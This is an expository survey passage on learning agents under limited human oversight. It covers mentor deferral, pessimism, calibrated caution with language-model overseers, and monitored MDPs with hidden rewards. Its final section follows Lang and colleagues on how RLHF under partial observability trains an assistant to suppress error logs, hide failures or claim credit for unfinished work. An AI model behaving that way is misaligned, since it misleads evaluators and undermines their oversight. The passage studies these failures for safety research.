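One reader of Kosoy's work objected that an advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't be expected to take over sensibly when the agent is halfway through building one. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary, which would count as part of the environment, and write down their reasoning in it before acting on a complicated plan. Since the advisor would not build a reactor without an explanation of reactors, the agent would have to write an explanation too. The reader replied that this was essentially the same as making the agent transparent. Kosoy agreed, but thought it an advantage that transparency would come from the learning process itself rather than from a separate technique.

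The diary is still a proposal with no formal analysis, and Kosoy sees a gap in it. An agent could write down every argument the advisor might have thought of in favor of a plan and leave out all the arguments against it.

Another critic imagined an agent that wants paperclips and has built a robot that copies itself and turns everything into paperclips. The advisor sees a complicated gadget and does not realise what it does. Kosoy answered that a sensible advisor does nothing they don't understand, so the agent would not either. The critic then asked whether the method adds any safety beyond having a person review every action. Kosoy said that the current version more or less amounts to such a review, done conservatively and with far fewer questions. That seems a fair account of what the theorem offers, and it still requires an advisor who already has good judgement.

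Kosoy had conceded in 2017 that the requirement was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The requirement also excludes one of the uses Kosoy cares about most, an AI system that prevents disasters people could not prevent themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, reported in *New paper* (2019) that a later variant deals with catastrophes the advisor could not have mitigated alone. That variant allows the advisor a small probability of losing long-run value. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raises the same difficulty about a further delegative scheme, which still needs people to behave well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated estimates of the chance of success.

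The agent's hypotheses must also include the truth, or something close to it. The critic who gave the paperclip example thought this might be the main difficulty. Kosoy holds that any highly capable agent needs rich models of the world, including people, so modelling the advisor as well adds little difficulty. The critic was not persuaded and expected many more hypotheses to fit capable behaviour than to fit behaviour that is both capable and safe, though neither had a proof.

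Michael Cohen raised a more technical objection in a comment on the 2017 post. One step in the proof discards all states that the agent cannot reach from the starting state. Cohen wrote that this might leave just one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to *ergodic* environments, in which the agent can always get back to any state. The objection appears to confuse being able to reach a state from the start with being able to return from it. In the example with actions *a* and *b*, the agent can reach the trap from the start but cannot return. The proof therefore keeps the trap, and the theorem applies even though the environment is not ergodic. The agent also does not have to revisit states to learn, because the bound depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of states, although the number of states must be finite.

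### Matching a mentor who may not be optimal

Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a different agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their proposal drops the requirement that the advisor, whom they call a mentor, sometimes acts optimally. The agent builds a set of world-models, starting with the most probable and adding more until their total probability passes a threshold. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. It can also defer to the mentor.

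In the home and away example, the model in which being away is worth +1 has a probability of 0.92. At a threshold of 0.90, the set contains only that model, so the agent would go. At 0.95, the set also contains the model in which being away is worth −10, so the agent would not go by itself. The agent's decision depends on the designer's choice of threshold, as it earlier depended on the prior.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value comes to at least match the mentor's, while its probability of deferring falls to zero. Given an assumption about the agent's class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids causing unprecedented events with high probability, even if the designers cannot specify which events they fear. When something has never happened, no observation counts against a model in which it leads to the lowest possible reward. A pessimistic agent that keeps such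 a model in its set has reason to avoid the event, even if the event would be beneficial, such as the first use of a cure.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied irreversible mistakes in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. Repeated small risks lower a product much more than they lower an average. With a 99.9 per cent chance of safety in each round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

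They first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor in a fixed share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then show that the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its regret relative to the mentor both approach zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn in the ordinary setting, where catastrophes don't occur, and if the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. The transfer assumption matters most where situations that look alike differ greatly in danger, as with the robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor.

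A sequel by Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach from separate rounds to environments where each action changes the next state. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time, even though some mistakes are permanent. The agent still needs a mentor and must be able to transfer knowledge between similar states.

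### Adjusting caution after mistakes

A designer may not know how cautious the agent should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose setting the level of caution from experience. Their agent always has a harmless baseline action available, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each action *a*. The penalty Δ(*a*) adds up how far each overseer's score for *a* differs from its score for the baseline. If *U*(*a*) is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is, the agent picks the one with the highest

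$$U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a).$$

After each step it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes its caution λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the loss rate the designer will tolerate and η is now a step size. A harmful action raises λ, and each harmless one lowers it a little.

Let $\bar\lambda$ be the level at which the agent always chooses the baseline. If the starting level $\lambda_0$ is not above $\bar\lambda + \eta$, the average loss over the first *n* steps is at most

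$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

With an α of 0.05, a $\bar\lambda$ of 1, a starting level of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the bound is 0.16 after 100 steps and about 0.051 after 10,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires finitely many states and actions, a baseline that never causes loss, a positive penalty for every other action, and a loss that the agent observes after every step. Overman and Bayati show that delayed or noisy observations weaken the bound only moderately.

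They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which people have marked unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
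| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

A player that never left the baseline collected about a third less reward than the unrestrained player. Rewards varied a good deal between runs, so the 15 per cent setting's small lead over no oversight means little. The experiment also met two of the theorem's assumptions by design. It counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful option, which served as the baseline, and other calls to Sonnet 4.5 detected the violations. In a second test, on programming tasks, the method also kept the share of sabotaged code that got through close to the target.

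This agent learns caution from harm it has already done, so it offers little protection against a trap. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that meets a long-run target of 5 per cent can still fall into a trap on its first turn.

The method also depends on what the overseers can perceive. Suppose no action can add more than 1 to usefulness. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough to rule them all out. But if the overseers can barely tell a harmful action from the baseline and its penalty is 0.01, λ may have to rise to 100. A harmless action with a penalty of 0.5 would then need to add 50 to usefulness before the agent took it, so in practice the agent would stay with the baseline.

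## Rewards that exist but are not always shown

Overman and Bayati's agent has to observe a loss after every step. A robot in a real flat often couldn't, because the owner would be at work or the robot would be in a room without sensors. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this situation. In its example, a robot does household chores and gets its rewards from the owner and some smart sensors. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, and the floor may dry before the owner returns. The robot should still avoid spills, because its task has not changed and the owner would have penalised the spill if they had seen it.

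Their model, the monitored Markov decision process, has two parts. The *environment* has states and actions, as before, and produces a reward after every action. The *monitor* determines whether the agent sees that reward. It has states and actions of its own. A monitor state might be that the owner is at home, and a monitor action might be to call them over. Using the monitor can also carry a cost, which the model treats as a second reward. After each step the agent sees either the environment's reward or a blank, written ⊥. Its goal is to maximise

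$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,(r^E_t + r^M_t)$$

where $r^E$ is the environment's reward, $r^M$ is the monitor's and γ is the discount factor. The sum includes all the rewards the agent never saw.

Most of the results assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that any reward it shows is the real one, so they don't cover evaluators who guess at what they did not see.

### A blank is not a zero

Parisi and colleagues use three places, A, B and C, to show how an agent can misinterpret a reward it isn't shown. The agent can ask to see its reward on any move, with no penalty for asking. A round trip between A and B brings rewards of −10 and +2, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C brings −1 and +1, for a total of 0, which is the best the agent can do. But an agent that counts unseen rewards as 0 will ask only on the moves with positive rewards. It then counts 2 for each trip between A and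 B and only 1 for each trip between B and C, so it keeps going back to A and actually gets −8 each time.

They then compared five ways of handling blanks on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal earns 1, and seeing a reward costs 0.2 per step. A second version adds cells with a penalty of 10. In a third, the agent switches the monitor on and off by walking into a button. Over 100 runs, each method always settled on the same policy:

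| What the agent does with a blank | Basic grid | With penalties | With penalties and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Skips that step when learning | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Learns the two rewards' values separately, then picks the action with the highest sum | best policy | best policy | wrong |
| Learns them separately, but puts the environment's reward first | best policy | best policy | wrong |
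| Fills in the average of the rewards it saw there earlier | best policy | best policy | best policy |

The agent that counted hidden rewards as 0 walked over the penalty cells without asking to see the reward, and asked only when it was about to reach the goal. The agent that skipped hidden rewards never learned what to do with the monitor off. In the button version, it moved at random whenever it started with the monitor off.

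Filling in an average reward works because the average depends only on the environment's state and action, not on whether anyone was watching. A robot penalized for spilling water in front of its owner therefore expects the same penalty when it is alone. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method eventually finds the best policy if the agent can always get from any state to any other, if every reward is visible in some circumstances, and if the monitor never shows a false reward. But the method learns more slowly than an agent that sees every reward, which was up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

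### Two coins and a button

An agent can fill in an average only after it has seen some rewards, and the usual ways of exploring may prevent it from seeing them. Many rely on *optimism*: the agent assumes that whatever it hasn't tried is excellent, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the result is disappointing. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which optimism fails. A corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right, and the agent starts next to the small one. It gets a coin's reward whether or not it is being monitored, but it sees the reward only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button reduces its total reward.

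To put numbers on this, suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, the large one is six steps away, the discount factor is 0.99, and the button is on the way and costs 0.2. The agent starts out believing that both coins are worth 1:

| Plan | What the agent expects | What it would really get |
|---|---|---|
| Take the near coin | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Take the far coin | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Push the button, then take the far coin | 0.75 | 0.75 |

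The agent takes the near coin but sees a blank instead of the reward, so it still believes the coin is worth 1 and takes it again in every later round. Each time, it gets 0.85 less than it could have. If it could see the reward, its estimate would fall to 0.1 and it would walk right the next time.

Pushing the button gives the agent only information, and it reduces the reward for a trip by 0.2, whatever the coins are worth. One monitored trip to each coin would reduce the agent's reward by about 0.4 in total, but from then on the agent would gain 0.85 per round without pushing the button again.

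Drawing a hypothesis at random and following its best policy doesn't help either, because the best policy never presses the button under any hypothesis about the coins.

The remedy that Parisi and colleagues propose takes rewards out of exploration altogether. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's actions and states. At time *t* it finds the least-tried combination, which it has tried *N* times, and heads for it if

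$$\frac{\log t}{N}$$

exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it does what currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, the agent explores at step 1,000 if there is anything it has tried fewer than seven times, and at step 1,000,000 if there is anything it has tried fewer than 14 times. To find its way, it learns a separate set of values in which arriving at the chosen combination counts as 1 and everything else as 0. It can always see whether it has arrived, so blanks don't interfere, and sooner or later it pushes the button.

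The share of time the agent spends exploring shrinks towards zero. With 20 combinations and journeys that average at most ten steps, the upper bound on that share is about 20 per cent after 10,000 steps and 0.3 per cent after a million.

The researchers tested six methods on small grids with several kinds of monitor, including one in which the agent could ask many experts, but only one, chosen at random, was available at a time. Only their own method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Plain optimism did very well when actions had predictable results and all rewards were visible, but hiding the non-zero rewards at random half the time was enough to make it converge on worse policies.

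### When some rewards never appear

If the robot has chores to do in the evening and the owner is never home then, no button will help. Parisi and colleagues call two problems indistinguishable if the agent would see the same things with the same probabilities in both, whatever it did. A problem is *solvable* if one policy is best in every problem indistinguishable from it. Otherwise it is *unsolvable*, and the agent cannot learn which policy is best, however much it explores. This test is close to Skalse and colleagues' test for harmless ambiguity, applied to rewards that the monitor hides.

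Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, use a stricter definition of "solvable", under which a problem is unsolvable if even one reward is never visible. Under the looser definition, a problem can be solvable even if some rewards stay hidden. For example, if door L is worth 1 and the robot knows that door T can't be worth more than 0.5, it doesn't need to find out exactly what T is worth.

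For unsolvable problems, both groups suggest choosing the policy with the best worst case. This policy is simple to compute. Lowering a reward can never increase the total a policy collects, so every policy does worst when each hidden reward has its lowest possible value. The agent can assume these values and plan as usual. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of three moves. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and one to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of the third move, so it takes the gold, even if the third move leads to the chest. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent reasons similarly but can also defer to a mentor.

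### Exploring first, then assuming the worst

An agent that starts out pessimistic will avoid every reward it hasn't seen yet, including those it could have seen with a little effort, while an optimistic agent will keep trying to see a reward that never appears. Monitored MBIE-EB, an algorithm developed by Kazemipour and colleagues, handles this by alternating between two kinds of episode.

In an *observe* episode, the agent looks for rewards it has never seen. Suppose it has tried an action *n* times and got a blank each time. The reward might really be hidden, or it might show up only rarely. The agent calculates the highest chance of seeing the reward that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures,

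$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

and uses it as a bonus for trying again. Here β sets how sure the agent wants to be. With β equal to 3, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, the bonus is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. The agent gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear.

In an *optimise* episode, the agent assigns the lowest possible value to every reward it has not yet seen. It stays optimistic about everything else, adding bonuses that shrink as it gathers data. In the experiments, the number of *observe* episodes grew only logarithmically with the total number of episodes, so they became rarer over time.

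Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent comes within ε of the best worst-case value on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *H* is the longest an episode can last, and ρ is the smallest chance, above zero, of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows rewards one time in 20, the bound is 20 times as large as when it always shows them. They also show, for a simpler problem, that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The other factors are so large that the bound has little practical use. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, they multiply to ten trillion before one has counted a single state, and Kazemipour and colleagues tuned the algorithm's settings by hand instead.

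Under the guarantee, the agent will collect at least as much reward as it planned for, because the real rewards can't be lower than the values it fills in.

The main test was a grid with gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1, a snake worth −10 and some cells whose rewards the agent could never see. A button turned the monitor on, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. Over 30 runs, Monitored MBIE-EB learned to walk to the chest while avoiding the snake and the cells with hidden rewards. It did so even when the monitor showed rewards only 5 per cent of the time, though learning took much longer. When the researchers supplied the monitor's rules in advance, it needed 30 per cent fewer steps. Under the earlier method, which sends the agent to whatever it has tried least, the agent kept walking through the cells with hidden rewards. Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than the earlier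 method on 43 of 48 other benchmarks and about equally well on the remaining five.

The result on the hidden cells is less impressive than it sounds, because those cells were really worth −10, as the pessimistic agent assumed, and so the test could only favor pessimism. The older method failed because it started with random guesses about these cells and nothing corrected them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would have found the right policy in the long run if its initial guesses had been pessimistic. So the two methods performed differently in those cells because they had different priors, as in the home and away example.

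The designer also has to specify the lowest possible reward. Suppose the agent can reach the chest in 15 steps by a visible route or in ten by crossing one hidden cell. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut gains about 0.04. The agent takes the visible route if the designer sets the minimum reward to −10, but takes the shortcut if the minimum is −0.01. The monitor gives the agent no evidence to favour one setting over the other.

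### Watering plants where nobody looks

These algorithms keep a separate record for every state, so they cannot apply what they learned in one state to another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the records with neural networks. Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The grid has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many to record separately.

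In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. Nothing it saw could establish whether it should water plants on the right, so the problem is formally unsolvable. Even so, the network predicted rewards about equally well in both halves, and the robot watered the plants properly in both.

The researchers then put cacti in the right half of the room. Watering a cactus gives a reward of -1, but the robot was never shown this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different in its observations. The network had extrapolated as before, which worked for the plants because the designers had made them the same on both sides of the room. They had not done this for the cacti, so the extrapolation was wrong.

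To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks to predict reward, each from a different starting point. They repeatedly drew ten of these and improved the policy against the one that predicted the lowest reward. This time the robot had seen both plants and cacti on the left, and the right half also contained unfamiliar plants. With a single network, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, more often than the ordinary plants on the left. The more careful robot watered that kind about 80 per cent less often and ordinary plants slightly more often. Like ReQueST's disagreement score, the method fails if all the networks make the same mistake.

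### Apple tasting and the four rates of regret

A much older theory, partial monitoring, covers the case without states. In each round of a repeated game, a player picks an action and nature picks an outcome. Together these determine a loss and a signal, but the player sees only the signal. The player knows in advance which loss and signal each combination produces. Regret here is the player's total loss minus the total loss from playing the best single action in every round.

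In *apple tasting*, a seller has to decide about one apple after another, and only eating an apple reveals whether it is bad. Eating a good apple wastes a sale, and selling a bad one annoys a customer:

| Action | Loss if the apple is good | Loss if it is bad | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1 | 0 | "good" or "bad" |
| Sell | 0 | 1 | none |

To choose well, the seller has to know the difference between the two losses. Selling instead of eating changes the loss by −1 for a good apple and by +1 for a bad one, which can be written as (−1, 1). A signal can also be written as a pair, with a 1 for each outcome that produces it. "Good" is then (1, 0), "bad" is (0, 1) and no signal is (1, 1). Subtracting the "good" pair from the "bad" pair gives (−1, 1). In practice, the seller scores each "good" as −1 and each "bad" as +1, then takes the average to estimate how much worse selling is than eating.

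A game is *globally observable* if this works for every pair of actions that matter:

$$\ell_i - \ell_j \in \operatorname{span}\{\text{signals of all actions}\}$$

Here $\ell_i$ lists the losses of action *i* under each outcome, and the span contains every result of scaling and adding signals. The condition doesn't apply to actions that could never be best. Like the condition on door T's features, it concerns only differences.

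Gábor Bartók, Dean Foster and colleagues set out a classification of these games in 2014. When the numbers of actions and outcomes are finite, the best achievable regret in the worst case grows in one of only four ways, apart from constants and logarithms. Each has a version with apples:

| Version of the game | Growth of regret over *T* rounds | Size of that term after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
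| Customers don't mind bad apples, so selling is always best | none | 0 |
| Eating reveals whether an apple is bad | √*T* | 1,000 |
| Only a laboratory test, which always loses 1, reveals it | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Nothing reveals it | *T* | 1,000,000 |

Regret grows slowly in ordinary apple tasting because one of the two competing actions, tasting the apple, also reveals whether it is bad. If almost half the apples are bad, the seller must taste a great many to find out which action is better, but each wrong choice then adds very little regret.

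In the laboratory version, the seller can sell an apple, throw it away unopened or send it off for testing. Testing is never the best thing to do with an apple, so it plays the same role as the button in the corridor, and an optimistic seller would never choose it. Each test earns at least half a point less than the better of the other two actions, however close those are. After *m* tests, the seller's estimate of the share of bad apples is off by roughly 1/√*m*, and that error can reduce the total score by about *T*/√*m* over the whole game. Testing about *T*^(2/3) apples best balances these losses, and regret then grows at that rate too.

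In the last version, even eating an apple reveals nothing, perhaps because the seller cannot taste. The only signal is (1, 1), and no multiple of it equals (−1, 1), so the game is not globally observable. The seller sees the same thing whether all the apples are good or all are bad, and so eats the same number on average in both cases, say *n* out of *T*. The regret is *n* if the apples are good and *T* − *n* if they are bad. One of these is at least half of *T*, so no strategy can guarantee a regret below 500,000 over a million rounds.

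Assuming the worst does not change that growth rate, but it can limit losses when one mistake is much worse than the other. If a bad apple made a customer ill, at a loss of 100, a pessimistic seller would eat every apple and lose at most 1 per round. If all the apples were good, the seller would still lose a million over a million rounds.

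## An evaluator who sees only the log

The monitors in the previous section showed the agent either a true reward or nothing. Human evaluators, however, usually give ratings even for what they could not see. Lang and colleagues worked out what an agent learns from such ratings. In their main example, an assistant installs software on a computer, and the evaluator sees only the log.

### Suppressing an error message

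The assistant first installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. If it tries, it can log errors as usual or discard them by adding a short ending to the command. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a failure appears only if the assistant logs errors.

The driver is worth 1, CUDA is worth 10 and a failed attempt is worth −5. The evaluator also dislikes hidden failures, which lose a further *r*. Take *r* to be 1. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose they think the two are equally likely:

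| After installing the driver | True return | What the log contains | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | 1 | driver only | −2 |
| CUDA installs, with or without error logging | 11 | driver and CUDA | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | −4 | driver and an error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error suppressed | −5 | driver only | −2 |

The driver-only log looks worth −2 because that is the average of 1 and −5. A hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, yet it looks better than a visible one. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant's three options compare as follows:

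| Policy | True average return | How good it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the assistant to suppress errors.

Let *h* be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver. That log looks worth 1 − (5 + *r*)*h*, and a visible failure looks worth −4. Hiding errors pays as long as the first number is larger, which means

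$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

Hiding errors remains the assistant's better choice until the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure of a cover-up when *r* is 1, or 50 per cent sure when *r* is 5. The chance of success doesn't affect the threshold, because logging and suppressing errors differ only when the installation fails. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the trained assistant changed its behaviour exactly where the formula predicts.

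Suspicion can do harm too. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and *h* is 0.9:

| Policy | True average return | How good it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the installation has less than a one-in-three chance of success, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But stopping leaves the same log as a failed installation with its errors suppressed, so it looks like a cover-up to the evaluator. RLHF instead trains the assistant to attempt the installation with errors logged, even though it will probably fail, because the logged errors show that nothing was hidden. Unless the chance of success is zero, RLHF will not select stopping, however suspicious the evaluator is. Suppressing errors leaves the same log as stopping if the installation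 fails and a better one if it succeeds, so on average the evaluator rates it above stopping.

### The belief matrix

For the general case, Lang and colleagues represent the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix **B**, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible course of events. Each entry is the probability the evaluator gives those events after reading that log, so every row sums to 1. In the first case above, the row for the driver-only log has ½ under "stopped", ½ under "failed with the error suppressed" and 0 everywhere else.

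If *G* lists the true returns, then **B***G* lists how good each log looks. A noisily rational evaluator prefers log *o* to log *o′* with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')\big]\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw what happened, so it gives each course of events the value the evaluator gives its log. Let $J_{\text{obs}}$ be the average of these values under a policy, and $J$ the policy's true average return. With unlimited data, RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is not necessarily the one with the highest $J$. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

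This result requires *deterministic* observations, meaning that the same course of events always produces the same log. A deterministic log can still be ambiguous, as the driver-only log is. If chance also affected what the evaluator saw, the learner would have only an average of several choice probabilities, and applying the usual calculation to that average would not recover how good each course of events looks to the evaluator.

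### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A log can make events look better or worse than they were. Lang and colleagues write $\bar{E}^+$ for the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return under a policy, counting underestimates as zero, and $\bar{E}^-$ for the average amount by which they underestimate it. They then define two ways in which a policy can differ from the best one:

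- *Deceptive inflation*: $\bar{E}^+$ is higher and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher. The evaluator overestimates the policy more, and the policy looks better.
- *Overjustification*: $\bar{E}^-$ is lower and $J$ is lower. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy achieves less.

Neither definition mentions intentions. The paper illustrates overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week and spends the whole hour going through last week's work. The advisor is better informed than after a 15-minute summary, but no time remains to discuss what to do next.

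Their Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic observations and compares two policies. One looks best but isn't, and the other is truly best but doesn't look it. Relative to the second, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

$$\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J.$$

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. This difference equals $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$, so $\bar{E}^+$ must have risen or $\bar{E}^-$ must have fallen. A rise in $\bar{E}^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar{E}^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification. When the assistant hides errors, the difference rises from 0 to 1.5, entirely through overestimation. When it attempts the hopeless installation,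 the difference rises from −5.4 to 0 because the evaluator no longer underestimates anything.

The definitions cover more than their names suggest. Suppose outcomes *a* and *b* leave the same log and are worth 10 and −100, while *c* and *d* leave another log and are worth 5 and 0. An evaluator who thinks the two outcomes behind each log are equally likely rates the first log −45 and the second 2.5. An agent trained on these ratings chooses *c* if *d* carries a small risk of ending in *b*. The evaluator would have underestimated *a* by 55 and underestimates *c* by only 2.5, so this counts as overjustification, even though the agent made no special effort to show the evaluator anything.

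An agent may also give up reward to conceal events it didn't cause. Suppose it starts in a bad state worth −10 and can collect a reward of 1 on the next step, but doing so would reveal the bad start. The evaluator would then value the log at −9. If the agent skips the reward, the evaluator considers the bad state and a state worth 1 equally likely and values the log at −4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to skip the reward.

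All these failures depend on the evaluator having beliefs that don't match the agent's behaviour. Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would, on average, value it correctly. An evaluator who knows that the assistant always suppresses errors treats a driver-only log as a certain failure, worth −5, and so values the policy at 3, its true value. Lang and colleagues call the assumption of such an evaluator unrealistic.

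In some cases, no set of answers from the evaluator leads the agent to the best action. Suppose action *c* is the best of three but occasionally produces the same result as action *a*, while *b* always leaves the same log as a successful *c*. RLHF has to give *b* and a successful *c* the same value because their logs are identical. If that value is higher than *a*'s, the agent chooses *b*, because *b* never produces *a*'s result. If it is lower, the agent chooses *a*.

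### Proving that the work was done

In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library. Python is worth 1, NumPy is worth 5 and a failure is worth −1. By default, the log records a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one. A verbose setting also records a success, but the evaluator dislikes the long output this produces and subtracts 1 for it. If NumPy installs successfully half the time, the average value is 3 with the default setting, 2.5 with the verbose setting and 1 if the assistant stops after installing Python.

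Let *d* be the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent success when the log mentions only Python. That log looks worth 1 + 5*d*. If *d* is 0.9, stopping looks worth 5.5, so the assistant stops and gets credit for work it hasn't done. If *d* is 0.1, stopping looks worth only 1.5, so the assistant uses the verbose setting to prove its success. The assistant's choice changes at *d* = 0.3.

The default setting never looks best, whatever *d* is, because it leaves the same log as stopping if the installation succeeds and a worse one if it fails. In the simulations, the assistant behaved as predicted in all but four of the tested combinations of belief and dislike of long logs. In those four, it chose the verbose setting instead of stopping.

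### If the learner knows what the evaluator believes

So far, the learner has wrongly assumed that the evaluator saw everything. Now suppose the learner is given **B** exactly, along with unlimited comparisons. Because the evaluator's choices are noisily rational, the comparisons determine the differences in apparent value between logs, so the learner can recover **B***G* up to an additive constant.

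Another return function $\tilde{G}$ gives the same feedback if $\mathbf{B}(\tilde{G} - G)$ has the same value *c* for every log. Each row of **B** adds up to 1, so averaging leaves a constant unchanged, and the condition becomes

$$\mathbf{B}(\tilde{G} - G - c) = 0.$$

The *kernel* of **B**, written ker **B**, is the set of functions that **B** maps to zero. Each of these functions averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whichever log the evaluator reads.

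There is a further restriction, because a return is a sum of rewards for states and many lists of returns can't be written that way. Let Γ be the operation that turns a reward function into a return function. Its image, im Γ, contains all the returns that some reward function can produce. Theorem 5.2 states that $\tilde{G}$ fits all the feedback exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

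Lang and colleagues call this intersection the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines every return up to a constant, just as it would if the evaluator saw everything.

If two outcomes leave the same log and an evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the evaluator values the log at the average of the two outcomes' values. That average is 2 whether the outcomes are worth (2, 2) or (10, −6), so the feedback is identical. The difference between the two pairs, (8, −8), averages to zero and so lies in the kernel.

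A third outcome has its own log and is worth 3. If the true values are 2, 2 and 3, ordinary RLHF correctly chooses the third. A learner with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs might instead infer 10, −6 and 3, choose the first outcome and lose 1 relative to the best outcome. If the true values are −6, 10 and 3, the same choice loses 16. So a learner that accounts for what the evaluator cannot see can do worse than one that does not, depending on which compatible return function it picks.

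### When other logs fill the gap

Imperfect observation doesn't always leave the outcomes' values ambiguous. Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the evaluator mistakes each for the other a third of the time. If the evaluator allows for this and considers the outcomes equally likely beforehand, it will value the two observations at 0 and 1. These are different weighted averages of the outcomes' values, so the learner can recover the true difference of 3. If both outcomes always leave the same log, the learner has only one average, which isn't enough to recover the difference.

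In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears because rewards add up. The evaluator can recognise three courses of events with certainty: doing nothing, worth 0; failing to install NumPy without Python installed, worth −1; and failing to install it with Python installed, worth 0. The first two show that a failed attempt is worth 1 less than not trying. The same difference applies once Python is installed, so stopping after Python must be worth 1. If the Python-only log looks worth 5.5 and *d* is 0.9, a silent success must then be worth 6, which is the true total.

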